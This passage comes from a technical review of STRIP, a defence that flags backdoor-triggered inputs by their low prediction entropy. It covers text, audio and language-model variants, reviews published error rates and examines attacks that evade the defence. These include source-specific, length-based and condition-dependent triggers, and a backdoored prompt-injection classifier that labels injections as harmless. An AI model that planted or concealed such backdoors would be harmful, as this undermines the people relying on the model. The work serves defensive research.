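One version adds up the events over time, blends the resulting still pictures and repeats the blend unchanged at every time step. This removes the trigger completely, because a triggered recording and its clean original give the same picture. They therefore produce the same blended copies and the same score, so STRIP would flag triggered inputs only as often as their clean originals at any threshold.

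The other version adds the two recordings together one time step at a time, which preserves the timing. If the trigger has squeezed all of one recording's events into a single step, that burst will still stand out against the evenly spread events of the clean recording. The model can then respond to the burst, so STRIP might detect the trigger. Riaño and colleagues also built a detector that only checks how a recording's events are distributed over time. It detected their timing triggers without running the model.

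A defender who adapts STRIP to a new kind of input should avoid preprocessing that discards information the model uses, because an attacker can hide a trigger in that information.

### Judging a published result

A detection rate can't be interpreted without the FRR. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold from a target FRR but don't give its value with the results. Their best detection rate, 10.7%, would be no better than chance if the target was 10%, and a weak but real signal if it was 1%. An AUC helps because it doesn't depend on one threshold, but it can be high even when detection is poor at the low FRRs that a deployed system needs.

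A paper should report the attack success rate next to the detection rate, measured on the same inputs. One of the older attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison changed only 18% of the pixels it was meant to change. If STRIP fails to detect such an attack, that matters much less than if it fails to detect one that changed over 90%. The paper should also report the raw and the effective FAR, and state whether the effective FAR is a fraction of all triggered inputs or only of those that reached the target class.

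A paper should also state the number of copies and the blending weights. Someone who wants to show that an attack evades STRIP could choose weights that erase the trigger, or use so few copies that the scores are mostly noise. Baek and colleagues give both settings, so readers can see what went wrong in their test.

A claim that STRIP fails is more convincing if the same code catches an ordinary trigger, such as an opaque patch, on the same model design. Without this comparison, a reader can't rule out a programming error or poor settings. Zhang and colleagues' version of STRIP failed against all nine attacks they tried, so their results don't include a case where it works. A claim that STRIP succeeds is similarly more convincing if the FRR is measured on clean inputs that weren't used to set the threshold.

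For one attack, Zhang and colleagues report that STRIP caught 3.6% of the triggered images and classified 63.6% of all images correctly. They describe using equal numbers of clean and triggered images, but then overall accuracy could not exceed 51.8%, even if STRIP never flagged a clean image. Either the groups were unequal or one of the figures is wrong.

Very small samples can support some claims but not others. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a trigger that changes no pixel by more than one brightness level out of 255. They compare 20 images with their triggered versions to show that the trigger is invisible. Twenty pairs are enough for that, because such a small change would be invisible in almost any picture. They also write that detection tools can't find the trigger, which may well be true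 of STRIP, since the trigger depends on exact pixel values and blending changes nearly all of them.

Twenty images would be far too few to measure a detection rate. If STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images, its true detection rate could still be as high as 14%, and if it flagged all 20, its FAR could still be that high. With only 20 clean images to set the threshold, the defender could not aim for an FRR below about 5%. Measuring an FAR of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 triggered inputs, so the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues used is a reasonable standard.

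## Text and audio

STRIP can blend two images by adding their pixels, but words can't be added this way, so text needs another strong perturbation that leaves the trigger working. Gao and colleagues replace words in the input with words from other texts. Audio is easier because two recordings can be added much as two images can. The entropy score and the threshold work the same way for images, text and audio.

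### Replacing words

Gao and colleagues make each blended copy of a text as follows:

1. Draw a text at random from the held-out clean set.
2. Rank its words by TF-IDF, a measure of how characteristic a word is of one text.
3. Take the highest-ranked words, as many as make up 70% of the input's length.
4. Put them in place of the same number of words in the input, chosen at random.

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It is high for a word that occurs often in one text but appears in few others. In its simplest form,

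TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in the text) · log₂(texts in the collection / texts containing the word)

Suppose a collection has 10,000 film reviews, of which 9,900 contain "the" and 500 contain "boring". In a review with six uses of "the" and two of "boring", "the" scores 6 × log₂(10,000/9,900) = 0.09 and "boring" scores 2 × log₂(10,000/500) = 8.6. The ranking favours words that help indicate the class, which makes the disturbance stronger. But if the two texts are equally long, the copy receives 70% of the other text's words, so the ranking excludes only the least informative ones.

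Word replacement either leaves a trigger word intact in the copy or removes it, whereas image blending makes every part of a visual trigger fainter.

### How much of the trigger the model needs

With 70% of the words replaced, a single trigger word survives in 30% of the copies. A trigger of seven words survives complete in 0.3⁷ of them, or about 0.02%. (The exact figure for a 100-word text is 0.013%, because the defender replaces exactly 70 words.)

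Gao and colleagues used a seven-word trigger for 100-word IMDB film reviews, classified as positive or negative, and a ten-word trigger for 150-word consumer complaints, sorted into ten categories. They scattered the trigger words through the text at fixed positions, and the models assigned at least 99.5% of triggered texts to the target class. There is only about a 2% chance that at least one of 100 perturbed copies of a triggered review contains all seven words. If these backdoors needed the complete trigger, STRIP would fail on both tasks.

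The table shows the results for complaints with two types of network. An LSTM processes the text word by word and keeps a running memory, while a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) detects patterns in short sequences of words.

| FRR | LSTM threshold (bits) | LSTM FAR | 1D CNN threshold (bits) | 1D CNN FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.685 | 1.30% | 0.606 | 0.05% |
| 3% | 0.594 | 3.50% | 0.531 | 0.15% |
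| 1% | 0.426 | 19.6% | 0.370 | 6.10% |
| 0.5% | 0.336 | 36.9% | 0.321 | 13.1% |

STRIP works on text and audio, but it needs a higher false rejection rate (FRR) than it does for images. At an FRR of 1%, it missed about a fifth of the triggered complaints given to the LSTM, but none of the triggered images in the main CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that users may make detection easier by choosing a convolutional network, though they compared only one model of each type.

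The thresholds also allow a rough estimate of how many trigger words the model needs. The four LSTM thresholds lie almost exactly on a normal curve with a mean of 1.30 bits, so clean complaints probably averaged about that score. As before, the estimate assumes that a copy has an entropy of 0 if the trigger works and behaves like a copy of a clean input if it fails. The expected score of a triggered complaint then depends on how many of the ten words the model needs.

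| Trigger words needed | Copies in which the trigger fails | Expected score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.84 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.30 |

In the experiment, 96.5% of triggered complaints scored below 0.594 bits and 63% scored below 0.336. If the model had needed four of the ten trigger words, most complaints would have scored well above both values, so three or fewer must usually have been enough. This is probably because the ten words always appeared together in training, with the target label, so the model was never taught to ignore a few of them on their own.

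Gao and colleagues also trained LSTM complaint models with triggers of 1 to 15 randomly chosen words. The attack success rate was 69.86% with one word and between 97.4% and 99.97% with two or more. The false acceptance rate (FAR) fell as the trigger got longer, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the higher attack success rate. This explanation fits the one-word trigger, which failed on 30% of texts before the defender replaced any words, because the published FARs count those failures as misses. But the attack success rate hardly rose after the second word, while the chance that at least one trigger word survives in a perturbed copy kept growing, from 51% with two words to 83% with five and 97% with ten. Longer triggers were probably easier to detect mainly because at least one of their words was more likely to survive.

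A single trigger word that works reliably is therefore difficult for STRIP to detect. The word is missing from 70% of the copies, so the triggered text scores about 70% as high as the average clean one. STRIP would catch at least half of these texts at an FRR of 5% only if the standard deviation of the clean scores were below about 18% of their mean. Judging by their thresholds, it was about 28% for both complaint models.

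In two further tests, Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one complaint model. When all ten led to the same category, STRIP missed less than 2% of the triggered complaints for each trigger, at an FRR of 3%. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have exposed this attack, because accuracy on clean complaints fell from 79% to 64%. The same happened when each trigger had its own target category.

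### Tasks with two classes

Film reviews are harder for STRIP than complaints because they have only two classes, so half of the texts the defender draws share the input's class. Putting the most characteristic words of one positive review into another leaves it clearly positive, which lowers the scores of clean inputs.

Gao and colleagues solve this by drawing replacement words only from the opposite class. If the model classifies the input as "negative", for example, all the replacement words come from positive reviews. The table shows the effect on the IMDB model.

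| FRR | Threshold, both classes (bits) | FAR, both classes | Threshold, opposite class (bits) | FAR, opposite class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.196 | 6.50% | 0.317 | 0.65% |
| 3% | 0.180 | 10.3% | 0.293 | 2.05% |
| 1% | 0.137 | 24.0% | 0.255 | 7.10% |
| 0.5% | 0.119 | 32.6% | 0.215 | 19.9% |

Fitting a normal curve to each set of thresholds suggests that the mean clean score rose from about 0.33 to 0.50 bits. If so, the copies made with words from the input's own class must have averaged only about 0.17 bits. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, so the margin for error is small.

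Opposite-class replacement needs slightly more from the defender, who has to know the class of each held-out text from labels or the model's predictions. The model also has to classify the input before the defender can make the copies, so the input and its copies can't share a batch. With ten classes, the benefit would be much smaller.

In the journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues give an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%. The three models in the tables above had FARs of 2.05%, 3.50% and 0.15%, which average 1.9%. The average without the LSTM complaint model is exactly 1.1%, so they may have excluded it.

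### RAP: adding one word instead of replacing many

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, criticise STRIP for relying on triggers with several words. They argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will insert a single word or sentence, and STRIP will then remove the trigger from many of the copies it tests.

Their alternative, robustness-aware perturbation (RAP), adds a word without changing the rest of the text. The defender chooses a class to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word, then uses clean texts from that class to adjust the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The aim is for the word to lower the probability of the protected class by 0.1 to 0.3 when it appears at the start of such a text. No other part of the model changes.

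When the model assigns a new text to the protected class, the defender adds the word and runs the model again. They flag the text if the probability of that class falls by less than a threshold, because a trigger would keep the probability high. As in STRIP, the defender sets the threshold using clean data. RAP needs two predictions per input, while STRIP needs 21 when it uses 20 copies. However, RAP requires access to the model's embeddings and protects only the classes that the defender has prepared a word for.

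Yang and colleagues compared the two methods under three attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model that many text classifiers build on. The first attack used a rare word as its trigger, and the second used a neutral sentence. The third also used a rare word, but the attacker changed only that word's embedding. The table shows the FARs at a target FRR of 1%.

| Dataset (average words per text) | Rare word: STRIP | RAP | Sentence: STRIP | RAP | Embedding only: STRIP | RAP |
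|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (229) | 3.88% | 0.20% | 27.78% | 1.35% | 1.12% | 0.52% |
| Yelp business reviews (135) | 31.38% | 0.00% | 31.02% | 0.07% | 48.01% | 0.02% |
| Amazon product reviews (78) | 5.08% | 0.01% | 1.37% | 0.00% | 23.04% | 0.07% |
| Twitter posts (17) | 10.75% | 0.00% | 29.85% | 0.03% | 87.89% | 0.18% |
| Jigsaw online comments (64) | 72.84% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 0.08% | 68.82% | 9.67% |

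Averaged over the 15 cases, STRIP missed 35% of triggered texts and RAP missed 0.8%. These rates only count triggered texts that the model assigned to the target class, so failed triggers can't explain STRIP's misses. The difference was still large when a user retrained the backdoored model on clean data before deploying it, with STRIP missing between 11% and 71% of triggered texts, depending on the attack and dataset, and RAP missing at most 9%.

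The comparison favored STRIP in one respect, because Yang and colleagues tried replacing between 5% and 90% of the words and reported the best result for each attack and dataset. A defender without triggered texts could not do this. The best share ranged from 5% to 70%. For Twitter it was always 5%, or about one word in a 17-word post, so STRIP did best there when it barely changed the text. For trigger sentences it was 5% on four of the five datasets. Yang and colleagues note that losing a few words from the middle of a trigger sentence can also stop it from working, so not every backdoor responds to incomplete triggers as the complaint models did.

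Another of their experiments supports the idea behind STRIP. They inserted a one-word trigger into 200-word texts of random words and ran them through a backdoored model for Amazon reviews. The model assigned 99.56% of these texts to the target class, compared with 99.99% of real reviews containing the trigger. This matches what Tang and colleagues found when they pasted triggers onto random images. The trigger works without sensible text around it, so STRIP must be missing some triggered inputs because replacement removes the trigger word.

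RAP has also failed in later tests. In *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*, Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022) trained a backdoored model so that triggered texts lose about as much probability as clean ones when the defender adds a word. RAP's FAR rose from 16.5% to between 70% and 96%. The backdoor responds only when all three of its trigger words are present, which would make it hard for STRIP to detect too. When STRIP replaces 70% of the words, all three trigger words survive in only 2.7% of copies, so a triggered text should score almost the same as a clean one.

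### When triggered texts score higher than clean ones

STRIP did even worse in a second comparison on BERT. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested six attacks at an FRR of 5%. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts, STRIP missed an average of 77.4% of triggered texts and RAP missed 9.3%. On IMDB, the averages were 27.2% and 13.6%, but STRIP did better than RAP against three of the six attacks. In one case it caught every triggered review while RAP missed 36%. The paper's own detector missed an average of 0.5% on SST-2 and 3.1% on IMDB. It measures how far a text's activations lie from those of clean texts, so the defender needs access to the network's internals.

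One attack, which trains the backdoor into individual layers of the network, got every triggered text past STRIP on all three datasets in the study. Flagging 5% of texts at random would have caught about 5% of the triggered ones, so the triggered texts must have tended to score higher than clean ones, although STRIP assumes they score lower.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested STRIP on a small language model that Lelle had fine-tuned to sort prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack another language model. A phrase at the start of the prompt made the model label injections as harmless. STRIP's AUC was 0.0, meaning that every triggered prompt had higher entropy than every clean one. Entropy separated the two groups perfectly, but STRIP flags low-entropy inputs, so it would flag the clean prompts instead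 of the triggered ones.

This could happen if the model is very confident about nearly all the altered clean texts but splits its probability between the two classes when the trigger is partly damaged. Lelle advises checking the direction of the signal for each task. A defender has no triggered inputs for this check but could plant a harmless test backdoor in a separate copy of the model and see whether the scores rise or fall. The result would only be a guide, since the attacker's backdoor may behave differently.

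### Language models and triggers based on length

A classifier returns one list of probabilities for each input, while a language model returns a new list for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) adapts STRIP by computing the entropy of the first generated token only. This works well if the answer is a label, such as the topic of a news article, because the first token usually determines the label. It is less suitable for open-ended answers because many start with the same few words whatever the question.

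Wen and colleagues used this version to test an unusual trigger, the length of the input. Language models use each token's position to represent word order, so they also have information about the input's length. In the main STRIP experiment, a backdoored version of Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, gave the attacker's answer whenever a news article had at least 90 tokens. This trigger works whatever the article is about and leaves no suspicious word for a defender to find.

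To make the blended copies, Wen and colleagues added another clean text to the input instead of replacing words. Each addition made the input about 60 tokens longer. They made 15 copies of each input and tested 50 inputs in each length range on both the backdoored model and a clean one.

| Input length (tokens) | Approximate length after blending | Mean entropy, clean model (bits) | Mean entropy, backdoored model (bits) |
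|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of these inputs was long enough to activate the backdoor before blending. The added text pushed the copies past 90 tokens, so the test itself created the trigger. The low entropies in the lower rows show that the model has a backdoor, but the defender can't tell from them whether the original input would have activated it.

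STRIP is useless here for deciding which inputs to reject, because on the backdoored model a clean article of 70 tokens already scores close to 0, and a triggered one of 100 tokens can hardly score lower. If the held-out clean set contains many articles of about 70 tokens, the threshold will also be close to 0.

Triggers that require an exact length or a narrow range of lengths cause the opposite problem. If the backdoor works only at exactly 90 tokens, adding 60 tokens switches it off in every copy, so the triggered input scores like a clean one.

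Word replacement should suit length triggers better, because it leaves the number of words unchanged. Each copy would stay about as long as the original input, so only triggered inputs would keep a low entropy. Wen and colleagues did not test this. Word replacement would be less reliable for a trigger of one exact length, because the new words may contain more or fewer tokens than the old ones, which slightly changes the token count.

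A defender can look for this kind of backdoor by plotting the scores of clean inputs against their length. On the clean model in the table, entropy falls gently as inputs get longer, but on the backdoored model it collapses. Wen and colleagues recommend a more direct test: giving the model texts with similar meanings but different lengths and watching for an abrupt change in its behaviour.

Some backdoors in language models don't lead to one fixed answer. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) examines models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. It also reports that the scores of triggered and clean inputs overlapped heavily in a STRIP-style test that adds text to the input. They probably overlapped because the trigger only switches off the refusals. The model's output still depends on the request, so it can change with the added text even when the trigger works.

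The detector proposed in the same study joins the incoming input to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, then checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse it. This suits backdoors that suppress refusals, whereas STRIP was meant to work without knowing what the attacker wants.

### Mixing sounds

For audio, Gao and colleagues add a recording from the held-out clean set to the input. They tested this on one-second recordings of the spoken digits "zero" to "nine". The trigger was randomly generated noise that sounds like background noise and lasts the whole second.

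The audio experiments used two networks. A 1D CNN processes the sound wave directly, while a 2D CNN receives a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The attack success rates were 98.36% and 99.43%. The effective false acceptance rate (FAR) in the table excludes triggered inputs that STRIP missed but whose trigger failed to produce the attacker's chosen output.

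| FRR | 1D CNN, raw FAR | 1D CNN, effective FAR | 2D CNN, raw FAR | 2D CNN, effective FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% | 7.80% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% | 9.35% | 9.25% |

At an FRR of 3%, failed triggers account for about a third of the 1D network's misses. The 2D network's 109 misses at the same FRR all had working triggers. Mixing must have disrupted these triggers, or the remaining uncertainty was enough to lift the scores over a threshold of only 0.036 bits. The average audio FAR of 3.55% in the abstract is the effective FAR for the 1D network alone. Including the 2D network would raise the average to 4.5%.

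A 300-millisecond noise trigger had a higher attack success rate (96.45%) than triggers of 500 or 700 milliseconds (95.27% and 95.91%), and STRIP generally detected it better too. The triggers also covered different parts of the recording, so position and the particular noise may matter as much as length.

Gao and colleagues also planted two half-second triggers in one model, one in each half of the recording. When the triggers led to different digits, the FARs were 3.65% and 2.45% at an FRR of 3%. The trigger discussed earlier was the second of a pair that both led to "zero". At an FRR of 0.5%, STRIP missed 353 of the 2,000 inputs with this trigger, but the trigger had worked on only 5 of those. It had failed on the other 348, so the attack success rate was at most about 83%, and the low effective FAR was measured on a fairly weak attack.

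### SpeechGuard

Plain addition takes no account of volume. A loud recording can drown out the input along with its trigger, while a quiet one may hardly disturb it. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, a study first presented at a 2024 conference, adjust the volume of the added recording so that its strength relative to the input is always the same:

blended copy = input + α · added recording

α = √[Σ input² / (10^(q/10) · Σ added²)]

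The sums run over all the points of each sound wave, and q is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Xin and Lv set q to 10, which gives the input ten times as much energy as the added sound. α is 0.32 if the two recordings start with equal energy, and 0.16 if the added one starts with four times as much.

The audio tests used spoken digits and ten spoken commands, with 100 recordings for mixing with inputs and 1,000 for setting the threshold. One model was a 2D CNN, and the other was an LSTM with attention, which gives more weight to certain moments in the recording. The table shows the false acceptance rates at a false rejection rate of 1%.

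| Task and model | Random noise | Environmental noise | High-pitched pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, 2D CNN | 0% | 1.50% | 0.70% |
| Commands, LSTM with attention | 2.90% | 16.10% | 9.95% |
| Digits, 2D CNN | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Digits, LSTM with attention | 5.85% | 11.40% | 7.30% |

(The third trigger was a 6 kHz pulse. Xin and Lv describe it as ultrasonic and inaudible, but people can normally hear that pitch.)

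Every attack success rate was above 99.5%, so failed triggers explain little of the difference between the two models. Raising the FRR didn't always help much. For random noise on the digits, raising it from 1% to 5% only lowered the LSTM's FAR from 5.85% to 5.55%. Most of the missed recordings must therefore have scored well above the threshold, probably because mixing broke their triggers in many of the copies. Changing the mixing volume might help more with these recordings than raising the threshold.

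Xin and Lv do not report results for plain addition on the same models, so their experiment can't show how much the fixed ratio improves on the original method. The fixed ratio does make the strength of the disturbance easier to reproduce, because anyone repeating the test can use the same value of q.

SpeechGuard also tries to repair flagged recordings instead of rejecting them. A second network learns to mute the parts of the spectrogram that contain the trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in every test, and the model correctly recognised between 61% and 95% of the repaired recordings. Random noise was the hardest trigger to remove because it covers the same frequencies as the speech.

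Both audio studies used short recordings with one correct label each. A system that transcribes whole sentences produces a long series of outputs, and a trigger may change only a few words. Averaging entropy over the transcript could then hide the trigger's effect, much as averaging over all pixels does in semantic segmentation.

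## Triggers that work only on some classes

A source-specific trigger works only when the input also has features of a class the attacker chose, such as the shape and lettering of a stop sign. Blending leaves the trigger mostly visible but mixes those features with parts of another image. The predictions then vary roughly as they do for a clean input, so their entropy is high and STRIP accepts the input as clean.

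### How a backdoor comes to depend on the class

An attacker makes a backdoor source-specific by also adding triggered images from other classes, with their correct labels, to the training data. Tang and colleagues call these cover images and named the attack targeted contamination (TaCT). A model trained on triggered yield signs labelled "yield" learns that the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that the backdoor will be source-agnostic without this step.

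Many backdoors may lie somewhere between source-agnostic and source-specific, even if the attacker didn't intend it. Tang and colleagues poisoned the GTSRB traffic-sign data with 200 triggered images from a single class and no cover images. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but on only 54.6% of images across all 43 classes. Using 2,000 images from the same class raised the overall figure to 67.1%, while spreading 2,000 images over ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

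As described earlier, these same models nearly always responded to the trigger on images belonging to no class, but the trigger failed on almost half of the real signs. Features of another class can apparently outweigh a trigger even if nobody has trained the model to ignore it. This is a concern for STRIP because blending adds features of another class to most copies.

Cover images make the trigger depend much more on the class, and an attacker needs few of them. When 2% of the training data was mislabelled triggered images and another 0.1% was cover images (about 40 pictures), the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, so a buyer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

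### The STRIP team's own test

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on one source-specific backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The target class was "horse", and the source classes were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog and frog. The trigger worked on 98.20% of images from these seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ship images and 12.4% of truck images.

They then scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two distributions had different shapes but overlapped. Gao and colleagues give no error rates for this test. They suggest that a defender with some triggered samples could learn to tell the two groups apart, but STRIP is meant for defenders who have none. They conclude the method is not effective against source-specific triggers. They had placed these triggers outside their threat model, and they leave the problem to future work.

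This was a fairly easy case for STRIP because seven of the ten classes were source classes. About 70% of the blending images would have come from a source class, so most copies contained only source-class features and the trigger. By the earlier calculation for a CIFAR-10 model, STRIP flags an input at a 1% false rejection rate (FRR) if the trigger works in at least about 71% of its copies, and a backdoor with seven source classes could come close to that. With one source class, only about 10% of the blending images would come from that class.

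### Would an attacker bother?

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why source-specific backdoors may be less attractive to attackers. They argue that it is easier to fool a model on particular inputs with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake in a model that nobody has tampered with. They also point out that source-specific backdoors are harder to plant in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data, because an attacker can't alter images of classes that other participants hold.

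The comparison with adversarial examples is weak because an attacker usually has to compute an adversarial example separately for each input, whereas a source-specific trigger is one pattern that works on every input of the source class. Gao and colleagues themselves explain in their introduction that a camera may not pick up the tiny changes in an adversarial example, while a trigger can be a sticker. A trigger that works only on stop signs can also be a sticker, so it has the same advantage.

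The point about federated learning is reasonable but covers only one setting. In STRIP's threat model, the attacker can control the entire training process. Even an attacker who only supplies data may not need access to many classes. In their tests of STRIP, Tang and colleagues took cover images from two of the 43 traffic-sign classes and three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Some attackers also have a reason to prefer a selective trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little incentive to help other people's malware evade a detector. A trigger that protects all malware does more than such an attacker needs, and it leaves more traces in the model for a defender to find. The same applies to a corrupt administrator who wants access for one person. An attacker who gives up a universal trigger loses little and has a good chance of getting past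 STRIP.

### Error rates with one source class

Tang and colleagues tested STRIP against a backdoor with a single source class, using the code Gao and colleagues had released. For each dataset, they tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. They fixed the share of triggered images STRIP had to detect and reported how many clean images it flagged at that setting.

| Dataset and trigger | FRR when STRIP catches 95% | FRR when STRIP catches 99% |
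|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, source-agnostic | 1.82% | 4.66% |
| GTSRB, source-specific | 75.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 21.6% | 71.8% |

The source-agnostic rows show that the same code works on ordinary triggers, which makes the failure on source-specific ones convincing. STRIP still does better than chance on source-specific triggers. It catches 95% of triggered images while flagging 75.4% of clean inputs, whereas flagging inputs at random at that rate would catch only 75.4% of triggered images. But no service can reject three quarters, or even a fifth, of its ordinary users' inputs.

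As with the attacks on road scenes, a defender could not notice this failure from the clean scores alone.

### Does the number of classes matter?

STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. They argue that a source-specific trigger is most likely to keep working when the blending image also comes from the source class, because the blended copy then still has the features the backdoor depends on. With more classes, the defender draws such an image less often.

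If a task has K equally common classes, each draw has a 1/K chance of coming from a given source class. The chance that at least one of N draws does so is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴺ

| Classes | At least one in 10 copies | At least one in 100 copies | Average share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 43 | 21% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 5% | 39% | 0.5% |

The chance of drawing at least one source-class image overstates how well STRIP detects these triggers, because the entropy score is an average and one confident copy barely changes it. Raising N increases that chance but leaves the average share of such copies the same. For Gao and colleagues' GTSRB model, the same calculation as for CIFAR-10 shows that the trigger must work in about 85% of the copies for STRIP to detect it at a 1% FRR. With one source class in 43, only 2.3% of the copies, on average, are blended with a source-class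 image.

The argument has a further problem, because a clean stop sign blended with another stop sign also tends to get a confident prediction. The model classifies the clean copy as "stop" and the triggered copy as "speed limit", but the entropy score doesn't depend on which label the model predicts, so both copies lower it by a similar amount. Under random blending, drawing more source-class images would therefore do little to separate a triggered stop sign from a clean one. If STRIP detects a source-specific trigger, the reason is probably that the trigger also works in some copies blended with images from other classes. Those copies still contain part of the stop sign, which is sometimes enough for the trigger to work.

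The difference between the two datasets fits the class-count argument but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differed in their pictures and in their numbers of poisoned and cover images.

Tang and colleagues also tested STRIP by blending every input only with images from the source class, an advantage that a real defender would rarely have. The FRR at 95% detection fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB, and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. A shortage of source-class images therefore explains only part of the failure. Tang and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys some of the source-class features even when both images belong to that class. For example, two photographs of stop signs rarely line up, so blending them can obscure the features of both.

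### A trigger that protects one family of malware

Yang, Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that targets only part of a class. Their classifier labels Android apps as malicious or benign using 10,000 features, each of which an app either has or lacks. The trigger is a set of added features that should make the model classify an app as benign only if it belongs to the attacker's own malware family. The trigger works together with features that the family already shares.

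The experiment compared 2,000 clean apps with 2,000 triggered ones, mixing each app with 100 clean ones. The baseline was an ordinary trigger that works on any malware.

| Trigger | Success on own family | Success on other malware | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 15% FRR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% (all malware) | – | 97.0% | 33.5% | 0.801 |
| Selective, Mobisec family | 97.9% | 23.4% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 0.486 |
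| Selective, Leadbolt family | 92.7% | 8.7% | 97.2% | 90.0% | 0.396 |
| Selective, Tencentprotect family | 95.4% | 50.0% | 98.0% | 89.9% | 0.472 |

The AUC falls from moderately good to no better than guessing. But at a low FRR of 3%, STRIP was no better against either kind of trigger than flagging 3% of apps at random, and it missed 97% of apps even with the ordinary trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues suspect that adding two sparse lists of features creates combinations unlike any real app, which makes the model uncertain even when the trigger is present.

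The results for the selective triggers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The triggered apps included both malware and benign apps, but the Mobisec family has only 48 apps in the results. Unless the team used the same apps repeatedly, at least 97% of the 2,000 triggered apps were ones the trigger wasn't meant to affect. If STRIP had ranked all 48 Mobisec apps as more suspicious than every clean app and ranked the rest at random, the AUC would still have been only about 0.51. The other two families have 210 and 142 apps, so they have the same problem. A test on the protected apps alone would have been more informative, for the same reason that the effective FAR leaves out triggers that fail.

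The experiment still shows that a selective backdoor is practical. The poisoned apps made up only 0.1% of the training set, and all were benign and correctly labelled. The backdoor also evaded MNTD, a detector that uses a second model to recognise backdoored models. MNTD's AUC fell from 0.960 for the ordinary trigger to between 0.518 and 0.545 for the selective ones.

### A trigger that needs a smile or rain

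*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes triggers that work on inputs of any class, but only when the input also has some harmless feature. A face-recognition system might misidentify anyone who wears certain sunglasses while smiling, but identify them correctly if they wear the sunglasses without smiling. Yansong Gao and Surya Nepal worked on both this paper and STRIP.

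Their traffic-sign backdoor needed both a small white square and rain, which they added to the images with software. When the attacker supplied only training data, the trigger worked on 98.9% of rainy signs and 1.1% of dry ones. The attacker had again taught the model the difference by including correctly labelled triggered images, this time without rain.

The tests of STRIP used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean signs, and 300 triggered and 400 clean photographs of celebrities. The table shows the false acceptance rates (FARs).

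| Task and attacker's access | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 5% FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, data only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, full control of training | 100% | 100% |
| Faces, data only | 79.3% | 67.1% |
| Faces, full control of training | 76.0% | 62.9% |

At an FRR of 5%, flagging signs at random would have caught about 50 of the 1,000 triggered ones. STRIP caught five in one case and none in the other, so the triggered signs must have tended to score higher than the clean ones. Rain may be partly responsible. If most clean test signs were dry, the rain could have made the triggered signs harder to classify once blended.

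Otherwise, STRIP fails for much the same reason as it does with a source-specific trigger. Blending a rainy sign with a dry one makes the rain fainter, and the model has learned not to respond to the trigger in dry weather. Blending rainy inputs only with rainy images should preserve the rain, but the defender would have to guess which feature matters, and the attacker can choose from many. Ma, Qiu and colleagues also made backdoors that depended on an open mouth, on eyeglasses and, in a skin-diagnosis model, on whether the patient was under 55.

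### A trigger that has to be exact

Even a source-agnostic trigger can escape detection if the model responds only to a precise version of it. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained models on images with the full trigger and the attacker's label, and on images with a random 20% of the trigger missing and the correct label. The models learned to ignore incomplete triggers.

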